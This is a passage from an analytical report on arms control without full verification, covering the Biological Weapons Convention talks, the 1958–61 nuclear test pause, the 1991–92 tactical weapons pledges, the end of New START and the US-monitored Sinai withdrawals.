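Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report by the end of the group's August 2026 session. They have one more week, from 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different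 forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice, although it covers only the use of biological weapons.

The sharpest disputes are partly about trade. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the final decision on sales. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session.

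Even complete success in December would not produce inspectors, because the draft calls for another working group to discuss compliance and verification after the 2027 conference. Members agree on creating the group, but in February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban itself and the destruction of stocks. Many others wanted a wider remit, which for some included the convention's promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. In August the United States also questioned wording about legally binding measures. Kazakhstan (2024) had proposed a much larger body, an International Agency for Biological Security with its own executive council.

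The United States had seemed ready to go further. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats, because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

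The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and very little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before it was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

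Fluegel sees the speech mainly as a political opening and notes that no expert expects AI to solve the verification problem by itself. Software might find signs of a hidden programme in trade records or scientific papers, which would make it an improved form of national means. It could point to a suspicious building, but people with a right to enter would still have to establish what goes on there.

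The lack of such a right also hurts states that comply, because they have no agreed way to clear themselves. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of using more than 300 laboratories worldwide to violate the convention. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence. Russia has also objected to the United Nations mechanism for investigating alleged attacks. On 20 October it and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

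### Whether inspectors would have made the difference

Critics usually blame the Soviet violation on the convention's lack of inspectors. Fluegel calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings", and few people who know the Soviet case would disagree. But blaming the lack of inspectors assumes that they would have found the programme and that the Soviet Union would then have stopped.

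The best comparison is Iraq, which had signed the convention in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s. UN inspectors arrived in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, with wider powers than any government would accept by treaty. They visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, which Iraqi officials falsely said made animal feed. The inspectors made progress by tracing imports, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, and the inspectors learnt its full extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

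Even with extraordinary powers, inspectors needed four years in a defeated country. The Soviet programme was far larger and would have left more traces, but the Soviet Union could conceal it within a whole pharmaceutical industry, and its security service controlled every visit. The tour of January 1991 suggests that inspectors could have recognised weapons work at Obolensk, although the visitors knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Inspectors would probably have shortened the lag by several years, mostly by following up leads from defectors and accidents. Without such leads, a few routine visits might well have found nothing, and a clean report would have made later warnings easier to dismiss.

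Offensive Soviet work continued after Thatcher and Bush confronted Gorbachev about it, and Yeltsin ordered an end to it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Neither Britain nor the United States had imposed a serious penalty. The lack of inspectors explains much of the delay in discovering the breach, but very little of what happened between 1989 and 1992. The reluctance to punish cheating that the National Institute for Public Policy describes was as important in those years. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, adds that cheating may seem less risky to states without competing parties, independent organisations or a free press. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years, which would be much harder in a democracy.

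The convention's effect on other governments is harder to judge. Guthrie credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators feared. No government today says that it has them or wants them, and the best-documented violators since 1975, apart from the Soviet Union, are Iraq and South Africa. All three concealed their programmes, which suggests that the ban had given governments a reason to hide such weapons. But the weapons' military drawbacks would have put off many governments anyway, as they had the United States in 1969, and some programmes may have stayed secret. The US government still assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

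Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin by the 1991 war. It did not use them, but fear of American retaliation explains its restraint at least as well as respect for the ban does.

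## Nuclear restraint by reciprocal pledge: the test pause of 1958–1961 and the withdrawals of 1991–1992

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which was a treaty without inspectors, two episodes of nuclear restraint rested only on announcements. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Most of those weapons are gone, although nobody outside Russia knows how many it kept.

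### Three governments stop testing

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) counts 231 nuclear devices exploded in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American explosion about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a crew member later died. Protests against fallout spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He was drawn to the idea of pausing tests, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, wanted to continue them.

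At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. It had just completed a series and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little by an announcement that greatly embarrassed Washington. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first wanted to know whether anyone could monitor a ban. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

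On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries hurried through last tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and the testing stopped. The three governments had signed no agreement, and each had stated its own terms.

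### The dispute over underground tests

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air because its debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. The United States had detected the first Soviet nuclear test this way in 1949. An underground explosion, however, may produce only a tremor much like an earthquake's.

Early in 1959 the Americans told the Geneva conference that their latest underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected, so the scientists' report had been too hopeful. According to Burr and Montford, this claim later turned out to be wrong. Critics of the pause then raised *decoupling*, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Daley explains that the effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on the local rock, the difficulty of digging such a cavity in secret and any other traces the work would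 leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that these conditions would favor the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of discovery.

The Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. It eventually dropped its demand for a veto but still feared spying. That fear had some basis, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that Moscow feared inspectors might expose its vastly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union in "a relatively weak position".

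Washington was divided too. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, would have accepted an imperfect system because a cheat would still risk being caught. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted certainty, and a treaty needed the Senate's consent.

In spring 1960 the negotiators agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban every test except small underground ones, which a further voluntary pause would cover. Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev still had to settle how long the pause would last and how many inspections each country would accept, and were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals, and the summit collapsed.

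### Weaker promises, then fifty-nine tests

By then the original pledges had weakened. Eisenhower's one-year suspension was due to end on 31 October 1959, and he extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time reported. At the end of December he announced that the United States considered itself free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the West did, and Britain promised to wait as long as the talks continued. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet officials warned that tests by a NATO member might release them from their pledge.

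The pledges did not define a test either. Eisenhower decided that safety experiments with a nuclear yield smaller than the blast from a kilogram of TNT did not count as tests, and from 1960 scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out dozens of them.

John F. Kennedy, who succeeded him in January 1961, resisted pressure from the Pentagon and the laboratories to resume testing. Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his own military as tension over Berlin grew that summer. On 10 July he told Soviet weapons scientists to prepare for tests that autumn, and dismissed an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Khrushchev had publicly vowed for months not to be the first to resume, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). The Soviet government announced its decision on 31 August, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall,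 and exploded the first bomb the next day.

By early November the Soviet Union had conducted 59 tests, nearly all of them in the atmosphere. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the Hiroshima bomb, and no country has exploded a bigger one. American officials detected the large explosions at once but measured their yields less accurately, putting a test on 23 October at about 30 megatons, more than twice the figure Russia later published.

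Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by proposing an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, without inspections. Khrushchev refused. He said that testing could end only if the West accepted his plans for a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, and that the Soviet government had resumed "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. Kennedy had already ordered underground tests, and the first, a small one in Nevada, followed on 15 September. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, when it began a series of 31 tests over the Pacific. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

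The Geneva negotiators had spent most of three years arguing about how to detect secret underground tests, but the Soviet Union ended the pause with tests that were easy to detect. It had hidden its preparations for them. The United States detected the tests within hours but needed almost eight months to respond in kind. Kennedy said in March 1962 that a free country could not keep its best scientists waiting for experiments that might never take place, and that the United States would not again offer a moratorium without inspection. But the inspectors under discussion at Geneva would have investigated suspicious tremors, and they would probably have missed the preparations unless they also had a right to visit the test sites.

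The Soviet Union may not have broken an agreement, since Eisenhower had released the United States from its pledge in 1959 and France had tested four times. But Khrushchev had let the Americans rely on his word for weeks after deciding to break it. He suffered little for this. Even the most cautious of the non-aligned leaders then meeting in Belgrade criticised Moscow, but *Time* judged that Khrushchev had expected their anger and did not care. The threat of renewed American testing did not deter him either, perhaps because he assumed that the United States would eventually resume testing, as the Pentagon wanted.

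### Banning what outsiders could detect

By early 1963, negotiations for a complete ban were deadlocked, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven. American officials had first wanted 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later thought that eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections in late 1961 and renewed it a year later. The governments also disagreed about how the inspectors would work, so a compromise on the number would not have been enough to secure a ban.

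The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for some kind of agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. He had ruled out uninspected pauses fifteen months earlier, but he could be sure of detecting an atmospheric test. Khrushchev, who had rejected a partial ban until that spring, now accepted one, and in July negotiators in Moscow completed the text in less than two weeks.

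The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permitted underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The three governments relied on their own monitoring to police the ban. Debris and sound waves from explosions in the air and the sea travel far beyond the country responsible. In October, the United States launched the first of its *Vela* satellites to watch for explosions in space.

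The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were unconvinced by a complete ban but approved the partial one on condition that the government continued vigorous underground testing and improved its monitoring.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union never resumed testing in the atmosphere, but they carried out hundreds of tests underground. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. It also removed the fallout that had prompted street protests. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

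### The withdrawals of 1991–1992

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but one republic after another then declared independence, and many of them had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. The main concern was tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. They included artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and the warheads of short-range missiles. They were widely scattered and small enough to steal, and the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov later estimated that the Soviet Union had 21,700 of them.

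President George H. W. Bush spoke on television on 27 September, after about three weeks of preparation. He acted partly out of concern that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and on 29 January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's pledges on behalf of Russia and added to them. The main terms were as follows:

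| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Russian deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Withdraw and destroy all, some 2,000 | Destroy all | 2000 |
| Nuclear mines | Already retired | Destroy all | 1998 |
| Air-defence warheads | Already retired | Withdraw from the troops and destroy half | 1996 |
| Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Bring ashore, destroy many and store the rest | Bring ashore and destroy a third | 1995 |
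| Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft | Kept, though NATO soon halved its stock in Europe | Destroy half | 1996 |

Both sides also made gestures with their long-range weapons. Bush took the American bombers off alert for the first time since 1957 and cancelled several new missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. Gorbachev took his own bombers and some 500 missiles off alert and stopped nuclear testing for a year.

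The most urgent withdrawals were completed quickly. By May 1992 all the Soviet tactical weapons held outside Russia had been moved into the country, even though Ukraine had interrupted its shipments for several weeks that spring. In July Bush announced that the American weapons he had pledged to withdraw were back in the United States.

### Why nobody asked for checks

Eli Corin, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the pledges as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which bound the two countries politically but not legally and which neither could verify. The two countries used pledges partly because they were faster than a treaty. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union would have dissolved before another treaty that slow was finished. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute cites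 another advantage, that a president could act without asking a legislature for approval.

Verification would also have been very hard. Earlier treaties counted launchers, but a howitzer can fire both conventional and nuclear shells. Perkovich notes that attempts to limit nuclear systems with ranges under 500 kilometres made no progress, partly because nobody could verify whether a fighter plane was carrying a nuclear bomb or a conventional one. The only sure method would have been to count warheads in depots and watch workers take them apart, and neither government was ready to show the other how its warheads were built or guarded.

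Above all, the United States had little use for most of what it was giving up. Germany was united and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear shells could now reach only friendly countries or countries that hoped to become friendly. Bush invited the Soviet Union to match his cuts, but he had good reason to make them even if it refused.

The United States gained some contact with the work in Russia. From late 1991 Congress provided money, initially $400 million, to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. American officials also supplied containers and improved railway wagons for moving warheads, but none of this gave them a count of the warheads. In the mid-1990s the two governments discussed exchanging data on their stockpiles, but the talks ended in 1995 without agreement.

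### What Russia still has

The United States destroyed the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Nuclear depth bombs made up about half of its tactical naval weapons, and it destroyed all of them, along with half of the other naval types. It kept its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles in storage until it retired them in the early 2010s.

Russia clearly destroyed thousands of warheads too. It missed several deadlines and blamed a lack of money. In autumn 2004 it claimed to have cut its tactical arsenal by more than three-quarters. That same autumn Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. By 2020 the State Department was openly accusing Russia of failing to honour them. American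 officials have estimated that Russia still has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads.

Part of the dispute is over what Russia promised. Gorbachev said he would eliminate the nuclear warheads of tactical missiles but did not say whether Russia could later make new ones. Most Western analysts believe that Russia's Iskander missile, which entered service in 2006, can carry a nuclear warhead. A treaty would have defined the weapons and probably set up a commission for complaints, but under the pledges each government could interpret its own speech. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which had sent back its last Soviet ones in 1992.

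The United States was slow to respond to all this because nobody in Washington wanted nuclear artillery, which was also why the original cuts had been easy. The Pentagon did not propose a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy until 2018, when it cited Russia's advantage in short-range weapons. If the missile enters service on attack submarines in the 2030s as planned, the United States will also have reversed part of Bush's pledge.

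### Why the later pledges lasted longer

The two outcomes probably differed more because of what the governments were giving up than because of how the pledges were worded. In 1991 each side promised to get rid of weapons that had become a burden to it, while in 1958 the three governments stopped tests that their own laboratories and generals badly wanted. Public anger over fallout gave the three a shared interest in a pause, but that interest was weak and had little influence in Moscow once the Berlin crisis began.

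Reversibility supports the same conclusion. A pause in testing destroys nothing, and the Soviet Union set off its first explosion less than two months after Khrushchev ordered tests to resume. Warheads in a depot can return to the troops even faster, but replacing destroyed ones requires a factory. The United States had shut its only large plant for making plutonium cores in 1989, while Russia kept its production lines working, so destroying the same number of warheads was harder for the United States to reverse.

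Misplaced trust did limited damage in both cases. By later estimates the United States had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961, and one long series of tests could not close that gap. The harm from being wrong about Russia's tactical weapons is harder to judge. They did not affect the balance of long-range forces, which was American planners' main worry in the 1990s. They matter more now that Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and the United States has only about 200 tactical bombs. But verification might not have prevented this, because a treaty requiring it would probably have come too late to get the weapons out of the other republics.

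The second pause in nuclear testing, which has lasted far longer than the first, fits this explanation. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. By the time the pause began, the United States and the Soviet Union had conducted more than 1,700 tests between them and had much less to learn from another. A worldwide network of sensors also now detects explosions far smaller than those that worried the Geneva experts. The pause is still not secure. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American testing to restart "immediately", though his energy secretary soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion.

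### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces ended on 5 February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not ready for use. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

Verification under New START broke down well before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the limits, but the exchanges of data soon stopped too. For its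 last three years the treaty worked much like reciprocal pledges, monitored by satellites instead of inspectors.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and in its report on 2024 the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout the year. It thought Russia was probably close to the limit and might have gone slightly over at times. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) presents Russia's own complaint, that the United States had improperly stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers after converting them.

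On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never accepted it. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that when the treaty lapsed, he called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated" and asked for a "new, improved and modernized treaty". Thomas DiNanno of the State Department argued that an agreement with Russia alone no longer made sense, because it left out Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join talks while its forces are so much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each.

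The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). The United States made no matching public promise. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to reopen a high-level channel between their armed forces that had been closed since 2021.

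If there was such an understanding, it produced no result in the time allowed. On 5 August, six months after the treaty ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former Soviet republics, formally expressed regret that nobody had taken up the idea of keeping the limits, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

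It is not publicly known whether either country has since gone above 1,550. Independent estimates put each side at about 1,700 deployed warheads, but they do not prove that either has exceeded the limit, because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Both could expand quite fast by loading spare warheads onto missiles they already have. Congress prepared for an expansion in July 2025, when it set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes and barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026. The public funding gives Russia a reason to doubt American restraint, but it also means the United States prepared this step more openly than the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 tests. Russian satellites may be able to see reopened tubes, but they cannot see extra warheads on an existing missile.

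Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that these were the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired. Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, but China still wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. The three leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

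## Sinai, 1974–1982: phased withdrawal with a guarantor that also watched

Unlike the nuclear pledges, Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula had an outside power behind it. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in twenty-five years and were unlikely to settle on each other's word alone. Between 1974 and 1982 Israel returned the Sinai, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967, under two interim agreements and a peace treaty. The United States brokered all three, watched the forces on both sides, promised to respond to violations and gave both governments large amounts of aid. The peace has lasted more than four decades and is the best historical evidence that a guarantor can help an agreement hold. Because outsiders checked compliance throughout, it is much weaker evidence that a guarantor can replace verification.

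### Eight years of withdrawal

When the war of October 1973 ended, Egyptian troops held ground on the east bank of the Suez Canal, and Israeli troops had crossed to the west bank and surrounded an Egyptian army. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, flew back and forth between the two governments, and on 18 January 1974 their generals signed an agreement to separate the forces. Under its terms, which Kurt Waldheim (1974) sent to the Security Council in his *Letter Dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General*, Israel would pull back to a line east of the canal, Egypt would keep a strip along the east bank, and a UN force would stand between them. Each army also had to limit its troops and weapons in the area nearest the other, and the UN force carried out inspections to check those limits. According to the Israel State Archives' *The Agreement on Separation of Forces with Egypt*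 (2014), this was Israel's first withdrawal from land it had occupied in 1967.

| Agreement | What Israel gave up | What Egypt gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 1974, completed within 40 days | Its foothold west of the canal and a strip to the east | Limits on its troops east of the canal and a promise, made through Washington, to let Israeli cargoes through it |
| September 1975, completed within five months of a detailed protocol | The Gulf of Suez oil fields and the Mitla and Giddi passes | A pledge not to use force or a blockade, and passage for non-military cargoes |
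| Peace treaty, first phase, April 1979 to January 1980 | Everything west of a line from El Arish to Ras Muhammad | An end to the state of war, use of the canal by Israeli ships, then diplomatic relations and an end to the economic boycott |
| Peace treaty, second phase, by 25 April 1982 | The rest of Sinai | Permanent limits on its forces there |

The passes are the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. Under the 1975 agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975), Israel handed over the oil fields before it moved its troops. A UN buffer zone again separated the armies, and each could keep up to 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 guns in the strip on its side of the zone.

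Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, signed the peace treaty in Washington on 26 March 1979. The treaty (United Nations, *Egypt-Israel peace treaty*, 1979) divides the first phase of Israel's withdrawal into five steps, due two, three, five, seven and nine months after ratification. Egypt agreed to exchange ambassadors within a month of the last step. Israel then had another 27 months to leave the final third of the peninsula.

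### What each side stood to lose

This order limited the damage if either side defaulted. After the first withdrawal Israel still held the passes, where it could have blocked an Egyptian advance, and it could refuse to withdraw further. JTA's *Behind the Headlines March's Failure is August's Success*, a 1975 news agency report, noted that as far as anyone knew no Israeli cargo had used the canal in the three months since it reopened, despite Egypt's promise to allow it. The United States agreed that Israel need not begin the second withdrawal until Egypt kept that promise, and cargoes began to pass that autumn.

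When Israel gave up the last third of Sinai, its embassy in Cairo had been open for two years, which was some evidence of Egypt's good faith.

Israel's concessions were harder to reverse than Egypt's. The Israeli army could have driven back into Sinai within days, but only by starting a war. Israel could not quickly replace two large air bases, or oil fields that produced about 4.5 million tons a year. It also demolished most of its settlements there, including the town of Yamit.

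Egypt mainly gave diplomatic recognition, which it could quickly withdraw. But it had also reopened the canal and begun rebuilding the cities along it, and another war would have put both at risk. By making a separate peace, Egypt lost its membership of the Arab League for a decade, along with subsidies from the Arab oil states. Sadat could not easily have recovered either by breaking the treaty a year or two later.

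### How the Americans watched

The 1975 agreement allowed each country a listening post near the passes, with up to 250 staff. Up to 200 American civilians checked that the two posts did nothing except watch and listen. The Americans also ran three watch stations and several fields of electronic sensors, and had to immediately report any troops entering the passes to both governments and the UN force. American reconnaissance aircraft flew over the area every seven to ten days. Either government could ask for an earlier flight, and both received the results.

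These flights kept the detection lag, *D* in the earlier inequality, to about ten days for a large movement of tanks. In the passes, the lag was probably minutes. The monitors exposed few secrets because they were counting tanks and guns in a desert and didn't need to enter arms factories or headquarters. Egypt and Israel both wanted American support badly enough to accept American monitors, though Coe and Vaynman doubt that rivals can easily agree on an outsider to do such work.

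The negotiators also had to prevent a repeat of 1967. That May, Egypt had asked an earlier UN force to leave Sinai, the Secretary-General had agreed, and war had begun less than three weeks later. In 1975 the United States promised to keep its staff in Sinai unless they were in danger, their work was no longer necessary, or both Egypt and Israel asked them to leave. The peace treaty also prevented either country from dismissing the peacekeepers by itself.

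### A force outside the United Nations

The treaty divided the land on both sides of the border into four zones and limited the military forces allowed in each. These limits became Israel's main protection once it had no more land to withhold.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beginning at the canal | An Egyptian division of up to 22,000 men and 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | Up to 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons |
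| C | Eastern Sinai, beside the border | Peacekeepers and Egyptian civil police |
| D | A narrow strip on the Israeli side | Up to 4,000 Israeli infantry without tanks or artillery |

An Egyptian armoured force starting from Zone A would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open desert to reach Israel, which would give Israel time to call up the reserves its army depends on. Neither country could fly combat aircraft over Zones B and C.

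Egypt and Israel had intended UN troops to police the zones, but the Soviet Union and most Arab governments opposed the treaty. The mandate of the existing UN force lapsed in July 1979, and the American civilians from the passes took over much of the checking. In May 1981 the president of the Security Council announced that its members could not agree on a new force.

On the day of the treaty, President Jimmy Carter had promised Begin in a letter that if the Security Council failed to act, he would take the steps needed to ensure "an acceptable alternative multinational force" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Israel-Egypt Peace Treaty*, 1979). Ronald Reagan's administration kept the promise. On 3 August 1981 Egypt and Israel signed a protocol, with the United States as witness, that created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO).

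The protocol, published by the MFO, provided for up to 2,000 infantry in three battalions, as well as observers, aircraft and a coastal patrol. One battalion was American, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Pact for Sinai peace force completed by 3 nations* (1981) described this as the first time US troops would take part in Middle East peacekeeping. Egypt, Israel and the United States shared the cost equally. According to the MFO's *Origins*, this gave each an active interest in how the force worked.

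The MFO checks the zones at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either country asks. It reports a confirmed violation to both governments within a day, and the offender then has 48 hours to correct it. The force uses its "best efforts" to prevent violations but cannot compel a government to comply. Its two thousand lightly armed infantry could not have stopped an invasion, and the American battalion was based in the far south, around Sharm el-Sheikh, away from the main invasion routes.

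### Promises and payments

The United States made vaguer promises about violations than the word *guarantor* suggests. In January 1974 it told Israel that the two governments would consult about "the necessary reaction" to an Egyptian violation, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* (2015). A briefing paper from August 1975 in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists a commitment to support Israel in acting against Egypt among the unsettled issues. The final text, in the Office of the Historian's *Memoranda of Agreement* (1975), omits that commitment. The United States was only "prepared to consult" about what a violation meant and how it might respond.

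President Gerald Ford made Sadat the same promise about Israeli violations. These were assurances, since the United States accepted no duty to defend either country, and they were meant to be secret. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Agreement Between the Governments of Israel and the United States* (1975) includes a note in which Kissinger told his ambassador in Cairo to retrieve an earlier letter of assurances and deliver one from Ford instead, explaining that Congress did not normally see presidential correspondence. American newspapers soon revealed the agreements with Israel.

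In 1979 the United States went somewhat further. It promised Israel that it would take "such remedial measures as it deems appropriate" against a violation, which could include military ones, according to the text in USIP's *Memorandum of Agreement* (1979). If a violation threatened Israel's security, the United States would consider strengthening its forces in the region or sending emergency supplies. But it reserved the right to decide whether a violation had occurred. JTA's *U.S. Seeks to Defuse Egyptian Anger over U.S.-Israel Memorandum* reports that Herbert Hansell, a State Department lawyer, repeatedly stressed this to reporters. Carter offered to consult either Egypt or Israel about a breach, but Egypt objected that the memorandum was aimed at it alone.

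The United States was much more precise about oil. In 1975 it promised that for five years it would sell Israel any oil it needed but could not buy elsewhere, or a rationed share if the United States was short too. According to a paper published by the Senate Energy Committee, a later agreement extended the promise until November 1994, fifteen years after Israel gave up its last Sinai field. The 1979 settlement also entitled Israel to buy oil from the returned fields at the world price.

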